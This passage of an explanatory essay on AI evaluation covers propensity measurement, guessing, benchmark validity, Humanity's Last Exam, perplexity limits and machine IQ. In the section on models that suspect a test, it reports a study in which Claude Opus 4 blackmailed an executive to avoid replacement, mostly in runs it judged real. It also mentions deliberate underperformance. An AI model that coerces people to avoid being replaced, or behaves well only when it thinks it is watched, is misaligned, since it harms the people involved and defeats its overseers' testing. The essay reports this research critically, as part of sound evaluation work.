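where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and θ is the model's propensity on a scale that runs from about −3 to +3. The first curve lowers the chance of success when the model has too little of the propensity, and the second lowers it when the model has too much. If there is no upper limit, the second curve is always 1 and the formula becomes the ordinary item response model.

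The terms a′ and A correct a flaw in the simple product. With a slope of 1 and no correction, a model with exactly the right propensity would succeed only 78% of the time when the interval runs from −2 to +2, and 39% of the time when it runs from −0.5 to +0.5. That makes no sense. Choosing between a red pot with $100 and a blue pot with $101 leaves little room for a fondness for red, but a model with no colour preference should still choose correctly every time. The correction is

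a′ = a + exp(1/r) − 1 and A = 1 / σ(a′r)²

where a is the basic slope and r is half the width of the interval. Narrow intervals get steeper sides, and the chance of success in the middle is always 1.

One question from the study is a choice between three cars. The red one gets 19.2 miles per gallon, the blue one 14.9 and the yellow one 21.2, so yellow is the right answer. Positive values of θ mean a preference for red and negative values a preference for blue. The ideal interval is −2 to +2, so half its width is 2. If a is 1, then a′ is exp(0.5), or about 1.65, and A is about 1.075. The table shows the chance of choosing the yellow car.

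| The model's preference (θ) | First curve | Second curve | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3, below the interval | 0.161 | 1.000 | 0.17 |
| 0, in the middle | 0.964 | 0.964 | 1.00 |
| +1, inside the interval | 0.993 | 0.839 | 0.90 |
| +2, at the upper limit | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.54 |
| +3, above the interval | 1.000 | 0.161 | 0.17 |

A model at −3 will usually buy the blue car despite its fuel bills, and a model at +3 will usually buy the red one. At either limit the chance is close to one half, as it is in the ordinary formula when ability equals difficulty.

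To find the intervals, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a written description of each level of the propensity. For each question, GPT-4.1 then judged how far from neutral a test taker could be and still choose the best option more than half the time. The researchers estimated θ from the tested model's answers, as analysts estimate ability with the ordinary formula. As Voudouris and colleagues require, the intervals don't depend on the tested model's answers, but they do depend on GPT-4.1's judgement.

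A single ideal point would be simpler than an interval, but it wouldn't show how wide a range of preferences a question allows. A question on which colour preference makes no difference and a question that requires perfect neutrality both have their midpoint at zero, even though everybody falls within the first interval and almost nobody falls within the second.

### How much better do the predictions get?

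The study covered preference for red or blue, attitude to risk, introversion, and *ultracrepidarianism*, which means giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. The researchers wrote 1,412 easy questions, so that a wrong answer would usually reflect a bias and not a lack of ability. They asked 12 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and several open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered without special instructions and under seven instructions ranging from an absolute preference in one direction to an absolute preference in the other. For most models and propensities, the estimated θ had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the instructed preference.

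Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether tendencies help to predict performance. They took 360 reading questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying passage, so the right response was to say so. They trained a statistical program to predict which questions each model would get right. They first gave it only ratings of each question's demands on 18 capabilities, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of science, and then added each question's ideal interval for ultracrepidarianism.

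They scored the predictions by *AUROC*. If one question the model got right and one it got wrong are picked at random, AUROC is the probability that the program rated the first as the likelier success. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For nine models under neutral instructions, the average rose from 0.673 to 0.689, which means the program would put roughly two more of every hundred such pairs in the right order. The gain was about the same when the models were instructed to hold back or to overreach.

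A second test used six existing benchmarks, none designed around a propensity, including questions from the SAT and the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When the program had to predict results on a benchmark it hadn't trained on, adding propensities raised AUROC by 0.019 on average and improved predictions for 10 of 12 models. When it had trained on questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. Propensities seem to help most with unfamiliar tasks, for which evaluators most need better predictions.

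These results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Adding information about which questions are likely to make a model overreach slightly improved the program's predictions, but the program did not use the models' own estimated propensities. The results therefore do not show whether a propensity score from one test would predict a model's success on another, as an IQ score is supposed to do for a person. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and in dealings with other agents, but they leave those for later work.

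### Twenty-eight propensities

In October 2026, a team including some of the same researchers extended the method from four propensities to 28 in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper sorts them into five groups: survival (risk aversion and impatience), needs (such as the need for power), personality (the five traits that psychologists use most), influence (such as cooperativeness and narcissism) and values (such as tradition and security). The battery has 8,376 questions, each with one best option, one that a biased model would tend to choose, and one that is wrong for some other reason.

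GPT-4o wrote each question to fit a particular interval. A newer model, GPT-5.1, then judged the interval from the question without seeing the intended one. The two intervals matched exactly on 30.5% of questions and were within one level of each other at both ends on 83.2%. Among the larger question sets, the rate of exact matches ranged from 6.2% for psychopathy to 62.1% for cooperativeness. As Romero and colleagues acknowledge, this is only a check of consistency. Both models worked from the same definitions, and nobody knows what the right intervals are. The paper doesn't yet estimate any model's propensities.

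The battery has some gaps for anyone interested in major insights. It doesn't include curiosity, though Romero and colleagues may add it if related traits such as openness and intrinsic motivation don't cover it. Conscientiousness has one of the best predictive records in research on people, but the battery has only 72 questions on it, compared with 420 for each of half of the 28 propensities.

### Guessing

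Guessing may be the tendency with the most immediate practical importance. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, on which a model can decline to answer. The firm defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all the questions it fails to answer correctly. In October and November 2026, it reported rates from 4% to 59% for leading models.

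The firm didn't run every model at the same effort setting, which controls how much computation a model uses before it answers, so these rates don't strictly rank the models. But a gap between 4% and 59% is large enough to matter to users. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, so that an ordinary benchmark scores both at 60%. The model with the 59% rate gives about 24 wrong answers and declines to answer 16 times, while the model with the 4% rate gives about two wrong answers and declines 38 times.

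Benchmarks that give no credit for declining encourage guessing, since a guess might be right. Suppose instead that a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses c points, and declining scores zero. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). If a wrong answer about a drug dose loses nine points, the model should be more than 90% sure before answering. If a failed hypothesis loses only a tenth of a point because the experiment to test it is cheap, a 10% chance is good enough. Darwin's idea that species have fixed lifespans, for example, was wrong but used up little more than some pages in a notebook. A medical assistant should therefore need more confidence before guessing than a researcher does.

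A model may have a high hallucination rate because it has a propensity to guess rather than decline, or because it lacks the capability to distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. An evaluator could separate these causes by changing the penalty for wrong answers and telling the model about the change. If the model starts to decline the questions it would have got wrong but still answers the ones it would get right, it could already distinguish them. If it declines both kinds equally often, changing its propensity to guess won't fix the problem.

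### Prompts that change the result

In the experiments by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, a short set of instructions could turn most models from cautious to reckless. This doesn't show that the models lack tendencies of their own, because the instructions were blunt. One told the model to choose the safer option even when the risky one had a higher expected value. A model that complied showed obedience more than caution. The close match between the instructions and the estimated tendencies is useful mainly as a check that the method detects a bias when there is one.

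A user would want to know the estimates for models without instructions, but some of these are poor. The paper describes o1 as leaning towards introversion, with a θ of −0.94, but the standard error is 1.96, so the data are compatible with either strong introversion or strong extraversion. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, scored as extremely reckless (−2.79) without instructions and as fairly cautious (+1.33) when told to have no preference about risk. Either the wording of the prompt has a very large effect on that model or the estimates are unreliable.

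Voudouris and colleagues offer a partial answer to the objection. A fragile glass is still fragile in a padded box, but the glass and box together are a different object, and an engineer can measure how fragile either one is. In the same way, a model with one set of instructions is a different system from the same model with another. A company that sells a chatbot can test it with the exact instructions it will have when customers use it. The company would also want to know how much the chatbot's behaviour changes when a user adds instructions, because a model that drops its caution when asked isn't very safe. People also behave differently in different situations, but nobody can change a colleague's situation as completely as a developer can rewrite a prompt.

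### Models that suspect a test

A harder problem is models behaving differently because they think they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) had models handle a fictional company's email. The model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test.

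Those percentages don't prove that suspicion caused the restraint, because the researchers didn't assign the beliefs at random. The model might have noticed how artificial the story was in the same runs in which it looked for reasons not to act. Still, the gap is so large that a low rate of misbehaviour in a test is weak evidence about a model that has recognized the test.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less for measuring capabilities, because suspicion won't help it solve a problem it otherwise couldn't, though it might deliberately underperform. For propensities, the appearance of being watched is itself one of the incentives, so evaluators should run the same task with and without signs of monitoring and report the difference. However, they can only vary the signs they know about. A model may also notice that the names are too neat or that a crucial email arrives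 at a convenient moment, and it is difficult to remove every such clue.

Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by using records of ordinary work, as Sackett did with the supermarket tills. A company could check a random sample of its chatbot's past answers and count how often it made something up. This method is much less useful for rare and dangerous behaviour, because the harm has already happened by the time an example appears in the records.

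## What would make an AI benchmark score a valid measure?

A new model has no record of ordinary work, so people look at its benchmark scores to learn what it can do. A developer may conclude from a high score that the model can reason, or that it knows as much science as an expert. Whether the score supports either conclusion depends on what makes a test valid, and theorists of psychological testing have given three main answers.

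### Three accounts of validity

People trust a thermometer partly because its readings fit everything else they know about heat. They are low when water freezes, high when it boils, and higher near a fire than far from it. Cronbach and Meehl reasoned similarly in 1955 when they argued that a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a web of lawful relations that connects it to other constructs and to things people can observe. By this standard, a reasoning benchmark is valid if its scores relate to other scores as a theory of reasoning predicts.

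A parent deciding whether to keep a child home from school has to know whether the thermometer is accurate to half a degree, and whether a reading of 38°C means that the child is ill. The psychologists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane put questions like these at the centre of validity. In their account, validity applies to how a score is interpreted and used, not to the test itself. One benchmark could therefore be valid for choosing a coding assistant but invalid for deciding whether a model is safe to release. Anyone who relies on a score has to set out the argument from the test answers to the conclusion and support each step with evidence. Messick also counted the consequences of using the score as part of its validity.

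The psychologist Denny Borsboom and two colleagues proposed a stricter and simpler account in 2004. They argued that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. A thermometer measures temperature because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury rise or fall. To meet this standard, the designer of a reasoning benchmark would have to find something inside language models that can properly be called reasoning and show that it produces the scores.

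### The case for the network

The philosopher Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that benchmark designers should adopt Cronbach and Meehl's account. He thinks Borsboom's account demands too much, because researchers who study the inner workings of language models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the location of Paris, but nothing that convincingly corresponds to reasoning in general. He objects that Messick and Kane's account gives designers little help in working out what they are trying to measure. Kane accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need the support of a nomological network.

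In Freiesleben's procedure, designers draw the network before they write any questions. For reasoning, he borrows most of it from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted account of how human mental abilities are related. The network lists the tasks that make up reasoning, such as continuing number sequences and solving syllogisms. It also includes predictions, for instance that people who reason well tend to have good working memory, and that reasoning is unrelated to emotional intelligence.

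The designers then build a benchmark for each task. They check that its questions cover the task and that its scores agree with those of other benchmarks for the same task. If someone wants to use the scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms, the designers also check that high scorers fill in tax forms well. Next they combine the task scores into a reasoning score, test many models, and compare the correlations with the predicted ones. If the correlations don't match the predictions, either the benchmarks or the network could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because machine learning researchers are still new to validating them.

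Borsboom doubts that relations of this kind can ever determine what a psychological term means. Freiesleben replies that the networks in psychology are sparse because it is hard to test the same people on many abilities, whereas researchers can easily test the same language models on another benchmark.

Correlations between benchmark scores across models can mislead because models with more training tend to be better at nearly everything. The same problem affects the statistical factors that researchers extract from those scores. Suppose scores for reasoning and emotional intelligence each correlate at 0.8 with the amount of training and have no other connection. They will then correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. A designer who expected no correlation would look for faults in two benchmarks that may have none. The predicted correlation between reasoning and working memory would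 also appear whether or not the tests measured those abilities, just as shoe size correlates with mathematics marks across a primary school because older children have bigger feet and know more mathematics. Comparing only models with similar amounts of training would help, but it would leave few models to compare.

Freiesleben starts from a human network partly so that "reasoning" keeps its everyday meaning. He accepts that the right network for language models may be different. But if designers revise the network to fit the models, "reasoning" in their papers will no longer mean what readers think it means.

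The network seems most useful to someone deciding what a benchmark's questions should cover. Someone who wants to act on an existing score needs the kind of argument that Messick and Kane describe. Freiesleben mentions proposals to treat the accounts as complementary, which seems right.

### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

Many benchmark designers don't offer evidence of validity under any account. To find out how common this is, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 2,189 mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini, a language model, removed off-topic papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these and kept 445.

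One expert answered questions about each paper, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring, and its designers' conclusions. For 46 papers, a second expert independently answered the same questions. Their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so the review's percentages are less exact than they look.

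About a fifth of the papers didn't define what their benchmark was supposed to measure. Of the definitions given, 47.8% were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid. Designers relied entirely on *convenience sampling* (using whatever questions were easy to get) in 12.3% of the papers, and partly in another 27.0%.

Convenience sampling can hide a model's weaknesses. Students sit the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, without calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark made of AIME questions would not reveal that a model makes mistakes with larger numbers.

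Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. They consider the benchmark generally valid for what it covers.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | Clear, but reading comprehension and logic should have separate scores |
| Measure nothing else | Arithmetic slips cost marks; models could give a formula for software to work out |
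| Choose representative questions | Varied, but rewording some questions would make the test more robust |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | No problem, since the questions were new |
| Prepare for leaked questions | No hidden questions held in reserve |
| Use statistics to compare models | Several runs, with the spread of results |
| Analyse the errors | Not done |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | No explanation of how school mathematics relates to reasoning in general |

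The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It also records what designers wrote about validity rather than measuring validity itself. A benchmark might therefore predict real work well even if its designers never discussed validity, and meeting all eight recommendations doesn't guarantee that it will.

### An exam made of questions that models failed

*Humanity's Last Exam* came out in early 2025, too late for the review. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI created it because leading models were scoring above 90% on older tests. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. One question is how many paired tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports, and another is to translate a Palmyrene inscription on a Roman tombstone. About 41%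 of the questions are mathematics.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes how the exam's organizers made sure it was hard. Before submitting a question, contributors tried it on leading models of the time. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, and no more than one could get a multiple-choice question right. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts met this standard. Human reviewers and the organizers then chose 2,500 questions to publish and kept others private.

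The first scores were therefore bound to be low. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.1% and o1 scored 8.0%, and all three had been among the models used to reject questions. They scored above zero mainly because models don't give the same answer every time. DeepSeek-R1, which wasn't used to select questions, scored only 8.5%, so the questions weren't hard only for the models used to select them.

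Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of 2025, but the best score in January 2026 was 38.3%. By late November, the top score on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard was 54.8%. Some other tests give higher figures, partly because their set-up is different. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* had Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% on the 2,158 questions without images. A summary of Anthropic's own tests, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives Claude Mythos Preview 56.8% without tools and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code.

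If a developer says that a model has expert-level scientific knowledge because it scored 55% on a benchmark, the developer has to justify three inferences, in Kane's terms. The first is from the model's answers to its score, the second is from the score to performance on similar questions, and the third is from that performance to scientific work.

### From the answers to the score

Another language model, o3-mini, marks the exam by comparing each response with the official answer. The marks are only as accurate as those answers, and reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. After a public search for errors and two audits, the organizers estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the official answers. For biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%.

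The organizers' selection method probably made this worse. When a question's official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question looks hard and is kept. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers, nearly all of those 2,100 would have passed this screening and made up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that went on to human review.

Experts can disagree with a correct answer, so 15.4% is not exactly an error rate. If it were, a model that knew everything would score about 85%, and a model that scored 54.8% would have answered about 65% of the sound questions correctly.

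The scorer also has to decide how to score refusals. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions. In independent tests, the model ranked at or near the top when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions it refused, but much lower when refusals counted as failures. Counting refusals as failures makes sense for a user who needs an answer, but as a measure of what the model knows, it confuses what the model can do with what it tends to do.

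### From the score to similar questions

A score of 54.8% on 2,500 questions has a margin of error of about two percentage points. This margin reflects only chance in which questions were sampled. It assumes that the sample is typical, and this one isn't, because the organizers removed questions that older models could answer.

This makes the exam harder than specialist questions in general. Of the 70,000 attempts, about 81% failed the difficulty check, mostly because at least one older model got the question right. A new model that could answer all of those, plus 55% of the rest, would score about 92% on the whole collection. This calculation is rough, since some attempts were probably revisions of the same question. Still, the right score for the same model could be 55% or 92%, depending on which questions count as similar.

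*Contamination*, by contrast, makes scores too high. It happens when a test's questions or answers get into the text that developers train a model on, so the model can reproduce an answer instead of working it out. This can happen by accident, because people discuss well-known questions all over the web. Some designers put a *canary string*, a unique run of characters, into every copy of a test so that developers can find the test in their training text and remove it. That doesn't help if someone copies a question without the string.

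A model with web access can also look up the answers during the test. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with tools, it therefore blocked sites known to discuss the exam. Another model then read the transcripts, and Anthropic marked an answer wrong if Mythos Preview had clearly retrieved it from such a site.

Developers can also raise a score without a leak by repeatedly choosing whatever works best on a published test. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model, each of which would get 50% of all possible questions right, and announces the best result. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 52% on a 2,500-question exam and about 59% on a 100-question exam. Real versions of one model make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but developers make far more than 20 choices, which would increase it.

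The organizers kept a private set of questions to detect such problems. If a model scored 55% on the public questions and 40% on private ones of equal difficulty, about 15 points of its public score would probably be due to contamination or to choices that suited the published test. But Scale Labs doesn't report results on the private set. In September 2026, the organizers moved some private questions into *HLE-Rolling*, an updated version of the exam, to replace easy ones. This keeps the exam difficult, but scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and the questions they moved are no longer private.

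Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue in the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) that a bar exam shows something real about a human candidate but only test performance when an AI takes it, and that rising scores mean only that models have got better at the kinds of questions in the exam. They are right that evidence about people doesn't automatically carry over to machines. But researchers have to find out whether training for one test improves performance elsewhere, and Riemer and Peter assume that it doesn't. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing before their release, which remembering the answers to a published exam wouldn't explain.

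### From exam questions to scientific work

The black hole results are also better evidence about scientific work than any score on the exam. The exam's organizers excluded open-ended questions because software can't easily mark them, and told reviewers that questions beginning "Give a proof of" or "Explain why" are usually bad. Scientists spend much of their day on such questions and on deciding which to ask.

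The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and other contributors created the exam. Their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), says that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own.

Even "expert-level" is hard to interpret, because no one is an expert on hummingbird bones, Palmyrene and advanced algebra. A fair comparison would test specialists on questions in their own fields, written by other people. A hummingbird anatomist might answer no more than 55% of them correctly, or might get nearly all of them right. To treat the scores as a measure of scientific ability, researchers would also have to show that models with higher scores do better research.

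The score therefore supports a much narrower claim than the developer's. The model correctly answered more than half of a set of specialist questions that models had failed in 2024, and it may have seen some of them before.

### A measure as a speed limit

Kane's account is especially useful when someone proposes a new use for an old measure. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity* as the measure.

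Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one word (or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next word. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N words that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

Suppose a model gives the four words of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, its fourth root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. A model choosing between four equally likely words each time would get the same score. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

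The measure has some advantages over an exam. It needs no official answers or marker, and testers can avoid contamination by using text written after the model finished training. A model must also have learned some physics to predict the next line of a physics paper well.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures for perplexity and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable. He also warned that it is easy to game and would push companies towards more *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries tasks and the training rewards success. A model can get much better at programming this way without getting better at predicting ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity might not limit those gains.

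A limit would also give companies near it a reason to make their models look worse, whereas companies normally want their models to look as capable as possible. A company could nearly double its model's perplexity by averaging the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution, which gives every word in the vocabulary the same tiny probability. The model's first choice of word would not change. Inspectors would notice such a crude trick, but a company could find subtler ones.

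Perplexity could therefore be a good measure for a company tracking its own training and a poor one for an agreement between rivals. We couldn't learn this in advance from Cronbach and Meehl's network, because the correlations between perplexity and other measures come from models that nobody had built to stay under a limit.

### Ranking models with a flawed test

Some errors in a benchmark matter less when people use it only to compare models. Suppose 15% of an exam's official answers are wrong, and one model correctly answers 60% of the remaining questions while another answers 50%. They will score about 51% and 42.5% on the whole exam. Both scores are too low and the gap between them is too small, but the ranking is correct. Wrong official answers usually don't change a ranking, but contamination and refusals can, because they affect some models more than others.

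The margins of error also have to be small enough to distinguish between models. Scale Labs ranks one model above another only if their margins don't overlap. The leader, at 54.8%, is clearly ahead of the next model, at 46.5%, but the models in second, third and fourth place are within half a point of each other, which is too close for the exam to rank them.

The scores are even stronger evidence of progress over time. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the exam and the leader in November 2026 scored 54.8%, far too large a rise to be due to chance or to a fixed set of wrong answers. Contamination may explain part of the rise, but memorization is unlikely to explain all of it, because models began to solve open problems in mathematics and physics in the same period.

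Even a correct ranking may not be the one a user needs. Models taking the exam also give a confidence level for each answer, and Scale Labs reports how far this confidence is from their accuracy. The error is 39 points for the leader and 20 for the second-place model. Someone who can't check the answers might sensibly prefer the second model, which gets fewer questions right but whose stated confidence is a better guide to when to doubt it.

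Testers often combine several benchmarks because any one of them can be flawed. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* puts Fable 5.2 first of 74 models on a combined index, with 65 points against a median of 40. Averaging reduces the effect of flaws peculiar to one test, such as errors in the official answers, but not of flaws that all the tests share. If every test in an index consists of short tasks with checkable answers, the combined score still won't show how a model would do on a year-long research project.

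## Can machines be given an IQ?

A combined index of benchmark scores looks a lot like an IQ, since both reduce many different tests to one number. But a machine's "IQ" can mean a score on a human test, a profile based on a theory of human abilities, or a general factor extracted from many models' scores.

### Giving a human test to a model

*Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* reports that o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, scored 136 on the Mensa Norway IQ test, which is higher than about 99% of people would score. The essay calls such results comically inflated and attributes them to the tests' reliance on knowledge and speed. Knowledge can't explain much of this score, because the Mensa Norway test consists of abstract patterns. The test is also free online, so o3's training text may have included discussions of the answers.

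A score of 136 means the same thing for a model as for a person only if the test has *measurement invariance*. This requires that members of two groups who are equal in the ability the test is meant to measure have the same chance of answering each question correctly. A history exam in English lacks it if some candidates are still learning English, because a learner will score lower than a native speaker who knows as much history.

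Without invariance, a model's IQ depends on which questions the test includes. Suppose a model reasons as well as the average person and takes a test with ten questions about rare words and ten puzzles. On the scale of the item response model, where average ability is 0, the word questions have a difficulty of 1 for people but −3 for the model, because it has read far more. The puzzles have a difficulty of −1 for people but 2 for the model. If every question has a discrimination of 1, the average person gets ten right and the model gets 10.7, which gives the model an IQ of about 103. With 15 word questions and five puzzles, the average person gets 7.7 right and the model gets 14.9, which raises the model's IQ to about 125 even though its reasoning hasn't changed.

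The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that tests designed for humans rely on unstated assumptions, such as that the test taker hasn't memorized large portions of the internet. Another assumption is that a test taker who is asked to put digits in order must hold them in memory. People differ on this task because they can keep only a few digits in mind, but a model has the whole list in its input while it answers.

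A test that gives a model an absurd score may still work for people, though *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* argues that it must be flawed for them too. Counting rings gives the age of an oak in England, even though it doesn't work for a tree in a tropical forest without seasons. Similarly, vocabulary can be a good sign of reasoning ability among people who have all had a few decades to learn words, while being a poor one among language models.

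### An IQ study with contradictory marks

Reddy (2025) argues in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* that human tests and language models are fundamentally incompatible. The study reports model IQs from 85.0 to 121.4, but according to its abstract, the same models had near-zero accuracy on questions about crystallised knowledge. If that were right, it would be a striking failure of measurement invariance.

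Reddy marked each answer in two ways. Exact matching counted an answer as correct only if it was identical to the expected one. Reddy also used another language model as a judge of whether the answer contained the right idea. The table shows the judge's marks for four of the models, and two IQs that Reddy calculated for each, one from raw scores and one from an item response model.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
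|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ from raw scores | 121.4 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 85.0 |
| IQ from the item response model | 80.7 | 100.0 | 101.6 | 85.0 |
| Fluid reasoning | 67% | 84% | 46% | 79% |
| Crystallised knowledge | 36% | 48% | 27% | 62% |
| Mathematics | 80% | 97% | 46% | 86% |
| Reading and writing | 66% | 76% | 0% | 80% |

GPT-5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four abilities, yet its raw-score IQ is 21 points lower. Claude 3 Opus did better than GPT-4 on all four, yet its IQ is 14 points lower. GPT-5 and Claude 3 Opus also had higher average marks than those respective models under exact matching. No sensible conversion of marks into IQs could reverse these rankings, so the IQs can't be right, even if it is reasonable to give machines IQ tests.

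The near-zero accuracy is also a mistake. In Reddy's results, every model scored 100% on crystallised knowledge under exact matching, and the very low scores (0% to 20%) were for reading and writing. To show how strict exact matching is, the paper gives the example of a model that gets no marks for answering a question about the capital of France in a full sentence, because the expected answer was just "Paris." If exact matching was that strict, eight models could hardly all have scored 100%. Reddy calculates the chance of this as about 1 in 10¹²⁰, assuming that each model had a 50% chance on each question, and treats it as proof that the whole framework is absurd. But marking software that counted every answer as correct would always produce eight perfect scores, and that seems the most likely explanation.

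The printed instructions to the judge also award 1.0 for an incorrect answer, the same as for a correct one, though this may be a misprint. The study is evidence of faulty marking, though Reddy could still be right that human tests don't suit language models. A person who answered "The capital of France is Paris" would also fail an exact match, even though no human examiner would mark that answer wrong.

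### A profile borrowed from human psychology

Researchers can take a theory of human abilities and write tests of each ability for machines, instead of using a human test as it stands. They usually choose the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which is based on more than a century of *factor analysis*, a statistical method for finding groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together. The theory has three levels, with the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and about 70 narrow abilities, such as scanning a complicated picture quickly, at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow this theory, explicitly or implicitly.

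*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to define artificial general intelligence, a term people had used for everything from a good chatbot to a machine that outdoes every expert. Under this definition, an AI qualifies if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. A model can earn up to ten points for each of ten abilities, and a score of 100% meets the definition.

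| Ability (ten points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

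The total compares a model with a fixed standard, whereas an IQ ranks a person within a population. A model gets no extra points for being better than a well-educated adult at one ability, so even a model that solves open problems in physics gets at most ten points for mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score measures neither specialized know-how nor how much work AI could automate. They describe tasks rather than providing a fixed set of questions, so two evaluators could give the same model different scores.

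Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. An AI that scored 90% on speed and 0% on storing new memories would still earn nine points for speed, but Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain information between sessions is generally intelligent. GPT-5 did score zero on storing memories. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would therefore give it 0% instead of 57%. Weights matter much less in human testing because people's abilities are positively correlated.

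A theory that fits people may divide a machine's abilities into the wrong categories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says that validating the theory on humans can't establish whether the adapted questions measure the same thing in machines. It also criticizes the definition for not specifying whether a model has to act on its own or can wait for instructions.

Factor analysis also can't find an ability that all test takers have to the same degree, because it works from differences between them. If every adult understood equally well that objects continue to exist when out of sight, no factor for this would appear in human data. A machine could then match people on every ability in the theory and still lack an understanding that people take for granted.

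### A general factor among models

Researchers can avoid theories of human intelligence by applying factor analysis to the models' scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns, describes an early attempt that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published in 2024. They removed near-duplicates from 3,862 models on a public leaderboard, leaving 591. They expected to find several of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll abilities but couldn't separate them. A single factor, which they called "Artificial General Ability," accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.73.

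In humans, the general factor accounts for around 40% of the variation in test scores. The figure is higher for AI models, but the models on a leaderboard range from tiny experimental ones to systems hundreds of times larger, and the larger ones tend to do better on every task. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that machine intelligence is more unified than human intelligence.

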